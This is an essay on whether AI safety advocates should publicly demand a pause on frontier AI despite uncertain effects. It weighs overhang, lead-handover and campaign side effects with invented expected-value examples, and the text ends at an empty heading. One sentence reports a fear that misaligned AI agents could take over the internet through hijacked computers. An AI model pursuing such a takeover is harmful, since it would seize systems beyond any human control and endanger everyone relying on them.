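# Whether AI safety advocates should endorse a specific policy when its effects are uncertain

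## The dilemma for an advocate who is unsure of the policy

AI safety advocates try to convince the public, governments and companies that advanced artificial intelligence could do very great harm, up to human extinction, and that somebody should act before it does. They write open letters, lobby legislators, make videos and march. Sooner or later, most of them make a demand, which means they publicly ask an authority or a company to do something. The best-known demand is "Pause AI". Some people who take the danger seriously hesitate to make this demand. They think a pause might well help, but they also see a real chance that it would leave the world worse off, and the slogan is too short to express that doubt.

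*Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy* is a frank debate about this problem from October 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk has long been debated. Miles makes YouTube videos about AI safety. Elmore organises protests for a pause and, according to The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, was running the US side of the Pause AI movement. The third participant, a forum user called jacobjacob, brought them together because he was undecided about protests.

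Miles's protest sign read "Careful Now" because he wasn't sure what else he could fully endorse that would fit on a sign. He found AI policy so complicated that he didn't know what anyone should do. He said it "feels almost dishonest to yell that we should do policy X" when he thought there was at least a 20% chance that X would make things worse.

Elmore did not dispute the 20%. She replied that she would still advocate a policy in that position, because what the audience learns is "often a level or two above" the policy itself. People who see "Pause AI" come away thinking that AI is dangerous, that there is a solution other than building it, and that they could feasibly support that solution. She added that advocacy is closer to ordinary speech, in which nobody qualifies every statement, so a person can endorse a broad aim while being quite unsure which mechanism would achieve it.

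Somebody could check Elmore's claim about what audiences learn by asking them. Her point about broad aims is harder to apply to Miles, since it helps him only if he is unsure *which* pause to have. If his 20% is the chance that pausing itself backfires, using a vaguer word for it doesn't change that chance. Here Elmore relied on a judgement about policy, that most of the many conceivable versions of a pause would be good.

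Miles worried that people might take "Pause AI" to mean a halt to all AI, including narrow systems that would improve or save many lives. Elmore, the organiser, answered that she did mean development and deployment. She wanted developers to have to prove their systems safe, whereas critics now have to prove them dangerous. Her intended meaning was close to the one Miles considered a misunderstanding, so the two had wanted somewhat different policies when they attended the same protest a few weeks earlier.

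They also tried out wordings. One half-serious suggestion was "PauseAI: but not sure", which someone called a terrible idea. "Pause Frontier AI" and "Pause God-like AI" were better received because the extra word makes clear what should stop.

### Doubt about the danger and doubt about the remedy

Miles was unsure whether the policy being demanded would reduce the harm from AI or add to it. This doubt about the remedy is easily mistaken for doubt about the danger, which is uncertainty about whether, or how badly, AI will cause harm.

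Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has little doubt that AI is dangerous, but he doubts a pause enough to reject it. In 2025 he put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. Yet in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes that careful developers can build it safely.

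Someone who puts the risk at 1 in 4 is unsure of the outcome but needs no more persuading that the danger deserves a response. Amodei sells AI, which is a good reason to discount his view of a pause. But his beliefs are consistent with each other, and Miles, who runs no AI company, began the dialogue with a milder version of them.

Evidence that AI is dangerous can leave an advocate just as unsure whether a policy would help. An alarming incident may make someone think AI is more likely to be dangerous, but it does little to help them judge whether a pause would hand the lead to a less careful developer. If anything, it raises the stakes, because greater danger increases both the benefit of a pause that works and the harm from one that backfires. An advocate therefore can't answer the worry that a policy might backfire just by offering more evidence of danger.

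An advocate can also doubt one remedy while supporting another, or doubt a remedy at one time and support it later. Amodei rejects a pause but campaigns for slower progress. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to use the extra time to learn much about controlling stronger ones. He thinks it makes sense now because researchers can learn a great deal from current models.

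### What the demands ask for

Endorsing a demand means telling the public, in one's own name, that an authority or company should adopt the policy. This is a stronger act than explaining the policy or calling it worth studying. Miles's "Careful Now" shows that it is also stronger than attending a march.

Most of the demands concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI systems at a given time, so the systems they cover change as AI improves. In March 2023 the signatories of an open letter wanted laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and developers have long since built more powerful systems. Legislators who want a threshold that courts can apply tend to base it on the computation used in training instead. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill now before the US Congress, covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations,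 and a new secretary for AI would adjust the figure every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026).

A pause is a halt to the development of frontier AI, of stated or open length. Under that one word people propose very different things:

- **Who stops.** In a unilateral pause, one company or country halts without matching action by its rivals. In a coordinated pause, several halt together.
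- **What starts it.** A pause can begin at once, or it can be conditional, which means that it begins only when a stated trigger is met, such as a worrying result in a safety test.
- **What ends it.** The 2023 letter set a minimum of six months. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a plan for about ten years, in which chip makers would switch to chips that run existing models but are of no practical use for training new ones. The pause in the congressional bill would last until a new federal department had its staff and its safety rules in place. Elmore's version was "pause AI until it's safe".

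Whether someone supports a policy can depend on its details. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, complains that critics attack the crudest form of a unilateral pause. He defends a version in which the company moves its staff to safety research and products instead of dismissing them, and resumes training if its rivals do not follow. A person could think that version wise but an open-ended halt by a single company reckless, and a "Pause AI" sign would not show which one they supported.

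Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. The congressional bill's definition also includes any AI that can take actions that could destroy or disempower humanity. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns* reports that Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that superintelligence "is arriving". A ban on superintelligence is therefore aimed mainly at future systems, whereas a pause stops work that is under way.

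Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Amodei believes it has begun across the industry, and it is the main thing he wants to slow. One of his proposals, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), is a waiting period, possibly 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. He calls his general approach "pacing" and says explicitly that it does not mean halting training.

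### The available choices

Somebody with Miles's doubts can stay silent, warn without a demand, demand a direction or demand a mechanism.

An advocate who stays silent avoids endorsing a policy that backfires, but gives up whatever good demanding a policy would have done. Silence also leaves the debate to people who are less scrupulous or have more to gain.

A warning without a demand, such as "Careful Now", loses the people it persuades because it gives them nothing to ask for. Elmore thought this was a serious loss, since people given only information often don't know how to interpret it or act on it. A warning also carries a risk, because, as Miles pointed out, it is difficult to tell AI companies to take the danger seriously without also telling them that very powerful AI is possible, which might encourage them to pursue it.

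An advocate who demands only a direction ("Pause AI", "slow down") gives up control over what the authority does. Elmore accepted this and said that advocates push in a direction "rather than to precise coordinates". One reader of the dialogue objected that a public moved by an overly simple message might press politicians into shallow gestures. The objection has some force, since a legislature could answer a demand to pause with a measure the advocate thinks useless or harmful and describe it as what the protesters wanted.

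Demanding a specific mechanism, such as a computing threshold or a rule for chips, loses much of the audience and gives the advocate more details to be wrong about. Elmore had already been astonished by the confusion that even a demand she considered simple could cause. Her protest at Meta's San Francisco office in September 2023 called on the company not to share its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, with which others can run and alter it), and someone on Twitter even implied that this was racist towards foreign companies.

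An advocate can combine a short demand with a longer statement. Elmore told people at that protest where to find the full statement behind the slogan. But most passers-by read only the sign, so the advocate still has to decide what to put on it.

In 2023 an advocate mostly had to decide whether to endorse one small movement's slogan. By late 2026 there are several rival demands, some from people with the power to carry them out. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had asked the US government for tools to slow AI if needed. According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, Amodei called for a slower pace in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI joined him, while President Trump and the Chinese government dismissed the idea. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, the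 sponsors of the congressional bill, want a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI until federal rules exist. Sanders argued for the bill by saying that a driver racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes, not just ease off the gas, Common Dreams reports. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called for a walkout on 20 October under the slogan "Freeze AI Now", and the group has since begun a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier development. Democrats take control of Congress in January, and 64% of Americans told AP-NORC pollsters in September that AI was developing "too fast", so an advocate's demand now has some chance of becoming law, which makes doubts about its effects harder to put off.

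Before putting a demand on the sign, an advocate has to answer these questions, roughly in this order:

1. If the authority adopted the policy, how likely is it that things would get worse, and how much worse? Miles's 20% covers only the likelihood.
2. Is campaigning for the policy as good, or as bad, as the policy? Later in the dialogue Miles was convinced that pausing was better than not pausing, but not that advocating a pause was better than not advocating it. One of Elmore's fellow organisers leaned the other way: he was unsure of the pause and surer of the campaign.
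3. What should the advocate do if even the direction of the effect is unclear? Miles spoke of a feeling of "cluelessness" that did not fit the fervour he thought advocacy needs.
4. What do people who see the slogan actually come to believe or want?
5. Is it honest to make a simple demand while holding serious doubts about it?
6. How can the advocate state those doubts in public and keep the audience's trust?
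7. How specific should the demand be, and what should make the advocate change it?

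## Estimating whether the policy would make things worse

To decide whether he wants the policy, Miles has to consider his 20% estimate together with how much worse the bad outcome would be, and how much better the good outcome would be, than what would happen without the policy.

### Why "20% worse" settles nothing

Suppose a policy has a chance p of doing harm of size H and a chance 1 − p of doing good of size B. On average it does (1 − p)B of good and pH of harm, so it is worth having when

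(1 − p)B > pH.

Dividing both sides by pB gives the break-even rule:

H/B < (1 − p)/p.

The right-hand side is the ratio of harm to benefit above which the policy is no longer worth having. It is 4 (0.8/0.2) at p = 0.2, 1.5 at p = 0.4, and 1 at p = 0.5.

Whether an advocate should support a pause depends on how much harm it would do if it backfired, as well as on Miles's 20% estimate of the chance that it would. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pause that works lowers the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points. If a pause that backfires raises it by 5 points, the policy lowers the risk by 3 points on average (0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5). If a pause that backfires raises it by 30 points, the policy adds 2 points of risk on average. An advocate who accepts Miles's estimate should therefore support the pause only in the first case.

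A policy may also make little difference. Miles said the chance of harm was "at least" 20% and didn't divide up the rest. If he gave 20% to harm, 40% to benefit and 40% to no real difference (again an invented split), the break-even ratio would be 0.4/0.2, or 2. That is half the ratio he gets by assuming that a pause always helps when it doesn't hurt.

The rule assumes that an advocate can roughly estimate p, H and B, and it gives no extra weight to irreversible mistakes. Even so, an advocate can use it to identify what to estimate.

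### What a pause could gain

The policy's benefit is mostly that it buys time. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik Buterin, 2026) describes people who expect AI to cause serious problems for cybersecurity, biosecurity and politics very soon, and who think society needs much more time to adapt. Researchers could also use the time to work out how to control stronger systems.

More time might help even if researchers discovered nothing new. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, economist Robin Hanson's blog, expects nearly half the risk of an unregulated race to come from foolish mistakes, which less hurried developers could avoid by applying safety ideas they already have.

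Hanson doubts that a pause would teach people much about controlling powerful AI, because people mostly learn to control things by trying to control examples of them. By Amodei's reasoning, this objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now. But it still suggests that a ten-year pause, with the same models to study throughout, would probably not teach researchers ten times as much as a one-year pause.

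### Harms from stopping too much or for too long

One worry is that AI would jump forward when the pause ended. During the pause, factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep finding more efficient methods, building up an unused stock called the overhang. When the ban lifted, a developer could put all of it into one training run. If training runs normally grew fourfold a year (an invented figure), the first run after a two-year pause could be 16 times the size of the last one before it. That would only bring AI to where it would have been without the pause, but the sudden jump would be harmful because regulators and safety researchers would lose the warning that intermediate models would have given them.

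The overhang argument assumes that chips pile up at the same rate whether or not anyone may train on them. In *yams's Shortform*, a thread of short forum posts, yams calls the argument close to indefensible now that AI progress has itself sped up chip manufacture. A comment there adds that data centres have also prompted companies to build and restart nuclear power plants. If progress stops, much of this investment loses its purpose. This reply is strong for a long pause but weak for a six-month one, since a company that expected to resume training within months would be unlikely to cancel its orders. The switch to chips unsuited to training, which Nautilus describes, would keep training hardware from accumulating, so only methods would build up.

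A pause might also protect the companies that are already ahead. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, David Bellamy says that whoever has the strongest model today would dominate the market in an industry-wide freeze. Bellamy works at the Institute of Foundation Models, an open-source developer backed by the United Arab Emirates, and he estimates that the institute is six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, particularly objects to a slowdown that the big companies arrange privately. Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow down.

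Bellamy and Frosst have businesses to protect, but they are right that a rule making every company stop where it is would prevent those behind from catching up. A rule that instead capped all models at the level of today's best would let Bellamy's institute keep training until it caught up. If a legislature wrote the rule, companies would have less opportunity to design it for their own benefit.

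Hanson objected more broadly in September 2026 that regulation of a few frontier companies would have to spread to most computing. He estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for four years, though the true figure could be anywhere from threefold to thirtyfold. If the cost keeps falling tenfold a year, a job that costs $1 million today would cost $1,000 in three years, and far more firms and countries could afford AI as powerful as today's. To keep control of it, regulators would have to monitor specialised chips, then other chips, and perhaps most software, since there is no natural line between AI and other programs.

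He thinks regulating only the most powerful systems at any given time wouldn't solve this. If the rule held those systems back, more and more developers would catch up and need regulating too. Enforcing it would in effect take a world government, and today's global regulators can do little more than criticize. He also considers the word "pause" misleading, because researchers aren't close to dramatic gains in controlling AI and regulators could keep expressing concern for a very long time.

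His tenfold figure measures the cost of getting answers from a model, but a firm that can afford to run a powerful model can't necessarily afford to train one. The figure also comes from four years of heavy spending, which a pause would probably reduce. Regulating chip factories would slow the trend further, and Nautilus reports that a few firms have near-monopolies in the chip supply chain, so inspectors would have few places to watch. But the chips already sold would still exist, and methods would still improve. Hanson's objection is therefore serious for a pause of several decades but fairly weak for one of two years. He also accepts that a bad enough problem can justify unreliable and damaging remedies, so his objection is a reason to increase H and doesn't rule out a pause by itself.

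A pause would also delay some of AI's benefits. The summary of ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast discussion, lists "cancer cures and vibe-coding projects" as losses from an eighteen-month pause (vibe-coding is making software by describing it to an AI). The first loss would be far more serious. If AI would have produced a cure, people would die waiting for it, and an advocate has to count those deaths. But most proposals would stop only the training of new models and let people keep using existing ones, so the loss would be limited to what newer models would have added during the pause.

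### Would development ever restart?

If development never restarted, the loss of benefits would be permanent. Matthew Barnett, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, thinks there is a considerable chance of an indefinite ban in practice. He cites as precedents the bans on human cloning and on editing inheritable genes, which governments may never lift unless the bans become impossible to enforce.

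wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, arrives at a similar fear by way of the markets. According to this post of 30 November, AI advances in the short run because investment keeps growing, and that depends on momentum and the mood of investors. A pause would break the momentum and "probably equals an AI winter", a long collapse in funding and interest. Progress would then depend on Moore's law alone, the long-run trend towards more computing power for the same money. For wolajacy, never developing superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate risk to humanity's existence.

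Katja Grace, who also writes about AI risk on LessWrong, had argued nearly the opposite on 10 November. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) says that the stakes of overregulating AI are minuscule compared with those of underregulating it. She counts regulation that goes wrong as overregulation, because very often it will just slow AI down by accident. She also thinks AI development, once stopped, is unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time, since people will hardly forget about AI if it is as good as they say. She compares worrying about this to being on fire and not wanting anyone to put out the flames in case you can never get warm again.

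wolajacy's own premises support Grace on whether a stop would be permanent. If Moore's law continues, a given model gets cheaper to train every year, and eventually a modest investor can afford what takes a giant company today. Restarting would be slow, but only some other obstacle, such as a ban that stayed in force, would prevent it forever. AI has also recovered from winters in the 1970s and the late 1980s. Barnett's precedents are better evidence because they involve actual bans. But few people want to clone a human being, whereas companies and armies very much want better AI. A pause could well last longer than its advocates intended, but a permanent one seems unlikely.

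A long AI winter might be bad enough, depending on whose losses count. To someone who cares mainly about people alive today, a thirty-year winter is nearly as bad as a permanent one because so many of them would die before it ended. Someone who gives equal weight to later generations could accept a thirty-year delay in exchange for even a small reduction in the risk that those generations never exist. Grace's comparison of the stakes is much more convincing if later generations count equally.

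Another problem with her comparison is that it works only for harms that consist of delay, and a pause might raise the chance of catastrophe itself. If a careful company stops and a careless one builds superintelligence first, the mistake is as harmful as underregulation. This case should worry Miles most, and Grace leaves room for it by saying only that bad regulation will "very often" mean slowing.

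An advocate who adds all these harms together without discounting any will also overestimate the total, because some make others less likely. An overhang requires chips and methods to keep improving, whereas in an AI winter the funding for them disappears. Similarly, a pause can't both keep a company's rivals six months behind and let them overtake it.

### Handing the lead to a less careful developer

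A pause would hand the lead to a less careful developer only if other developers carried on, reached dangerous AI before the pausing developers resumed, and handled it worse than the pausing developers would have. With invented chances of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 for these steps, the chance of all three is 0.21, close to Miles's figure. If a treaty with inspections cut the chance of others carrying on to 0.2, the overall chance would fall to 0.06. An advocate who estimates each step separately can see which part of the doubt a better policy might remove.

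Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made a case of this kind in autumn 2026 in *Against SURA*, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted Alexander's definition in his reply, *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. SURA applies to people, companies and countries that are "alignment-pilled", meaning convinced that making AI reliably pursue what humans want is a serious and difficult problem. Such companies must stop even if they expect their rivals to race on, and their employees should quit, including those who work on safety. Such countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress whatever other countries do. Alexander objects that SURA has no plan for what happens if the race continues.

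Alexander supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he doubts it will happen and wants to keep a fallback, Plan C. In Buterin's summary of Plan C, the companies that take alignment seriously widen their lead over the rest. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they pause together and focus on making one system safe, then release it at the last moment before the others catch up. Alexander says SURA uses up this lead, leaving no good Plan C if Plan A fails.

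Mowshowitz agrees that a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, and that much of humanity's chance therefore lies with the fallback. He considers this Alexander's strongest point. He also accepts that SURA would damage Plan C if everyone carried it out in full, but he doesn't think anyone can infer from this whether a particular company or employee should stop. He expects reasonable forms of SURA to help even Plan C on balance, though he is unsure.

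In Irving's version of the pause, a company resumes training if its rivals don't follow, which is the plan that Alexander says is missing. The company can also define the pause in terms of its own teams, which is easier than negotiating a definition with competitors. Alexander thought it would be easier to get companies to promise that they would pause if others did. Irving disagrees, because keeping such a promise means acting on ambiguous evidence about rivals' behaviour, which companies tend not to do. But his own plan has a similar problem, because the company has to judge whether its rivals are going to follow. It could avoid this by announcing in advance a date for resuming training. A company with a six-month lead that paused for two months would then have about four months of its lead left, unless its rivals sped up.

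Buterin questions who counts as careful. He thinks Plan C amounts to the same thing as the openly nationalist case for racing, since the reasoning in both is that AI is dangerous, we are the good guys and we should therefore get there first. His test is whether the world would be better if everyone behaved that way, and he believes Plan C fails it. Every leading developer can see itself as the careful one and race for that reason, but they can't all be right. An advocate estimating the policy's effects should therefore discount a company's claim that it would be dangerous for that company in particular to stop.

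In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace (2026) quotes part of Alexander's reply to Buterin. Alexander repeats that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most alignment-pilled companies. He accepts that those companies might fail to agree to pause.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how safe the race would be without a pause. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Alexander puts the overall chance of disaster at 25% and gives a really good version of Plan C at least a 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, finds it "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve the problem with a lead of 6 to 12 months. These beliefs limit how large H and B can be. If the risk without a pause is 10%, a pause can remove at most 10 points of risk but could add up to 90. If the risk is 90%, a pause can remove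 up to 90 points and add at most 10. Greater danger therefore increases both the possible benefit and the possible harm only up to a point, and someone who is nearly certain that a race ends in disaster should think a failed pause can add little risk.

### Unilateral, international and conditional pauses

Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is a comic dialogue in which a supporter proposes a mutual pause with China and an opponent keeps replying that America can't pause unilaterally. The supporter asks in vain whether the problem is that China would refuse, that it would cheat, or that the world would lose the benefits of AI. Each of these would be a reasonable objection to a mutual pause. The opponent's objection, that China would race ahead, applies to a unilateral pause, which the supporter isn't proposing.

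The supporter in the dialogue wants each country to monitor the other's data centres, which he thinks would be less intrusive than nuclear monitoring has been. Under his proposal, the two governments would agree in advance on what would start the pause and what safeguards would end it, and people could keep using existing models throughout. He also argues that China has more reason to accept because it is losing the race. WKAR quotes Amodei's view that an agreement with China must either have "ironclad verifiability" or be so limited that cheating wouldn't threaten a country's military survival. A treaty that met neither condition might be worse than no treaty, since the side that kept it would fall behind without knowing.

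A conditional pause does little harm until its trigger is met. If it starts late, researchers will have stronger models to study, and companies may accept it more easily because they don't have to give up anything they are already doing. *AI Pause: The Case for ASAP* lists other common reasons for waiting and finds all of them questionable, including the idea that society has limited "pausing credit" and shouldn't use it early. The worst problem is probably the trigger. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argues on ModelTalk that nobody can measure the frontier. If he is right, a trigger might not go off until after somebody has built the dangerous model. A trigger that applies only to one country's companies also leaves their foreign rivals free to continue.

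The table gives a rough judgement of how each version affects the possible harms.

| Possible harm | Unilateral pause | Verified international pause | Conditional pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump from overhang | Limited, since rivals go on training | Large if factories keep making training chips | Depends on how long it lasts once triggered |
| Less careful developer takes the lead | Large, unless the pausing side resumes in time | Small if inspectors can catch cheating | Small only if the trigger also binds rivals |
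| Leading companies keep their lead | Small, since a leader who stops loses ground | Large if everyone must stop where they are | None before the trigger |
| Regulation spreads to most computing | Small for a company, larger for a country | Large if the pause lasts for decades | Testing from the start, limits only later |
| Benefits arrive late | Small, since rivals still supply them | Large | None before the trigger |
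| Development never restarts | Very unlikely | Unlikely but possible | Depends on what ends the pause |

A verified international pause greatly reduces the risk that a less careful developer takes the lead, but it causes more delay. That tradeoff is excellent if Grace is right about the stakes and terrible if wolajacy is. An open-ended unilateral pause makes the opposite tradeoff, with less delay but more risk that a less careful developer takes the lead. It is hard to see why anyone should want that unless they think the race is almost certainly fatal or that taking part in it is wrong in itself.

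The break-even rule can also give opposite answers for two versions of the same policy. Suppose, in an invented example, that an advocate thinks the harm from either pause would be twice the benefit, but gives an open-ended unilateral pause a 45% chance of backfiring and a verified international one a 10% chance. The unilateral pause breaks even if the harm is about 1.2 times the benefit, and the international one if it is 9 times, so the advocate should reject the first and support the second. If Miles's 20% was an average over everything that "Pause AI" might mean, it may not describe any actual policy.

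### Germany's nuclear exit

Nobody has paused frontier AI long enough to measure the effects, but governments have met other movements' demands to stop a dangerous technology. Germany's anti-nuclear movement had campaigned since the 1970s. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government shut down eight of the country's 17 reactors within months and set dates for closing the rest. The last three closed in April 2023.

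In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated what the closures up to 2017 had cost. They used hourly records of power plant operations and a machine learning model to estimate how the other plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They then estimated the effect of the closures as the difference between this and what happened. Simply comparing Germany before and after 2011 would have been misleading, because demand, fuel prices and the supply of wind and solar power also changed.

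Coal plants and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. Jarvis and his colleagues put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. In a 2019 working paper, they had estimated the cost at about $12 billion a year, with about 1,100 additional deaths annually. They concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the closures worthwhile.

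We can estimate the cost of the pollution from records, but not the benefit, because an accident that didn't happen leaves none. The break-even rule gives the accident risk that a defender of the closures has to believe they prevent. If a severe accident would cost €400 billion (an invented figure), the closures would have to prevent a yearly chance of between 0.75% and 2% to be worth €3 billion to €8 billion. That is about one severe accident every 50 to 130 years at the closed reactors alone. If an accident would cost ten times as much, the closures would have to prevent only a tenth of that chance.

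The study also ends before the last closures and the energy crisis of 2022. It compares the closures with keeping the reactors open, not with closing coal plants first, which would have avoided much of the pollution. It also takes the growth of wind and solar power as given, so it can't count any part the anti-nuclear movement played in promoting them. Any such contribution would matter in judging the movement, but it wouldn't reduce the harm to the people who breathed the smoke.

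Most of the harm in Germany came from what replaced the reactors, which is also the main worry about a unilateral AI pause. But replacement was much more certain in Germany, because electricity users need power every hour and other plants had to make up for the lost reactors almost at once, whereas no one has to train a new frontier model. As in Germany, the harm from an AI pause would probably be visible, in share prices, lost jobs and delayed medicines, but if the pause prevented a catastrophe, nobody could prove it.

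## Separating the value of the policy from the value of campaigning for it

Miles was more confident in a pause than in campaigning for one, while Elmore's fellow organiser was more confident in the campaigning. Both positions make sense, because the estimates in the last section are of a policy's effects once an authority has adopted it. An advocate can only make some policies more likely and others less likely, and affects many other things in the process.

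In his dialogue with Elmore, Miles said that he could break down even a complicated technical problem, but that with advocacy it was hard "to even know the sign of anything". Political actions often have the opposite of their intended effect, and people who claim to know which actions will work get few chances to test their theories. He also suspected that technology matters more than activism, and thought cheap clean energy would do more for the climate than campaigners would. Elmore agreed with much of this but thought good opportunities for advocacy still turn up, just as people sometimes find $20 on the ground.

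Miles's two reasons for hesitating are in tension. If activists are mostly "foam" on top of larger economic waves, as he put it, a badly chosen campaign can't do much harm either. He should worry about whether a campaign would help or harm only to the extent that he thinks campaigns have an effect.

### What a campaign changes besides the odds of its demand

Legislatures rarely enact exactly what campaigners ask for. A campaign for "Pause AI" might raise or lower the chance of an international treaty, a hasty national ban, a licensing system or a law on safety reports. A legislature that spends a session fighting over a ban may have no time left for a testing requirement that most members would have accepted.

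A campaign can also make people care more about a view they already hold. According to 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, large majorities in the US, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but they don't yet consider the issue extremely important. Politicians fear public opinion, and especially being blamed for a disaster they were warned about. A protest could therefore matter even if it persuades no one to support a pause. *Best practices already exist*, a post on the Alignment Forum, credits one person at the campaign group ControlAI with getting Canadian members of parliament from several parties on record and prompting hearings on superintelligence. It also counts 39 members of the US Congress, 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats, who had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control by mid-2026, up from a handful. These examples show increased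 attention to the risks, but politicians who discuss them may still vote against every policy meant to reduce them.

The attention may not last. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death. Attention can also encourage the wrong people. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) says the field long avoided publicity for fear of starting a race. Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*, which warned of the danger, helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. This risk was serious in 2014 but is much smaller now that governments and investors already know how powerful AI might become.

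Campaigns provoke opponents too. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims to have raised $140 million, according to Transformer. By comparison, the protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. The industry would have spent heavily against regulation anyway, so an advocate should count only the extra opposition that the campaign causes. Sympathisers may also do some of the damage. In April someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and the 20-year-old man whom police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer suggests that a broader movement could have channelled such anger into politics. Louder warnings of extinction might instead reach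 more people inclined to violence, and one attack is too little evidence to show which is more likely.

Campaigning also uses up goodwill and access that advocates could have used for something else. Elmore is now executive director of PauseAI US, which seeks an international treaty to pause frontier AI until it is safe. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, an interview with Shapira, she calls a safety researcher who joined Anthropic a "sellout". Shapira, who supports her organisation, asks whether this alienates allies for little benefit. The criticism might also deter a few people from joining the companies, which is presumably what Elmore wants.

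The loss matters most to people who expect to need the companies' help. In Mowshowitz's summary of Alexander's argument, a global pause benefits from mass awareness, educated politicians and technology for checking compliance, whereas the fallback of surviving without a pause benefits from companies that take alignment seriously. Some actions that help bring about a pause therefore make the fallback less likely to work. A campaign for Irving's milder pause would probably do less damage here, since it doesn't ask researchers to quit.

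Finally, public pressure can make companies work on appearances. The most useful safety research is often technical and hard to explain, so a company that wants to calm the public may spend its money on compliance and public relations instead. Legislators face the same temptation, since banning plastic straws is easier than cutting the pollution that matters most. Some people in AI safety therefore favour private lobbying of companies and officials but oppose campaigns aimed at the public. Their worry is reasonable where outsiders can't tell good safety work from a display of it, but less so where independent inspectors can. Public pressure also strengthens the safety staff inside a company, who can tell their managers that the public is watching.

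### Adding up the effects

An advocate can put these effects into one sum. For each policy *i* that the campaign makes more or less likely, let Δp*ᵢ* be the change in its probability and v*ᵢ* its value compared with adopting none of the policies. Let S be the value of all the side effects. Then

campaign value = Σ (Δp*ᵢ* × v*ᵢ*) + S.

The last section's estimates supply v for each policy, which is the good it does on average minus the harm. The policy the campaign promotes contributes one term to the sum, and the other terms can outweigh it. The attention a campaign attracts belongs in S only if it does something beyond changing the odds of the listed policies, such as drawing people into safety research. Otherwise the advocate counts its effect twice.

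Suppose an advocate campaigns for a verified international treaty worth 100 units. The campaign makes the treaty slightly more likely, but it also raises the chance of a botched national pause, which is worth −30 units. These numbers are invented.

| Effect of the campaign | Change in probability | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified treaty (the demand) | +1 point | 100 | +1.0 |
| Botched national pause | +2 points | −30 | −0.6 |
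| Attention | | | +0.3 |
| Backlash | | | −0.9 |
| **Total** | | | **−0.2** |

This is the situation Miles feared, in which the policy is good but campaigning for it does more harm than good. The two policies together contribute +0.4, but the backlash outweighs that.

Now suppose that another group demands a policy worth −10. Its campaign raises the chance of that policy by half a point, which contributes −0.05. It also alarms legislators enough to raise the chance of moderate regulation, worth 20, by 2 points, which contributes +0.40. With no side effects, the total is +0.35. The campaign is good although the policy it demands is bad, which is roughly what the protest organiser believed. (Whether a person may demand something without believing in it is a question about honesty, which the sum leaves out.)

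The second result is more secure than the first. In the first case, the total becomes positive if the backlash is −0.6 instead of −0.9, and nobody can measure backlash that precisely. In the second, the campaign needs to raise the chance of moderate regulation by only a quarter of a point to break even. An advocate who does this calculation should therefore pay more attention to how easily the sign changes than to the total.

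### Which pause a campaign would bring closer

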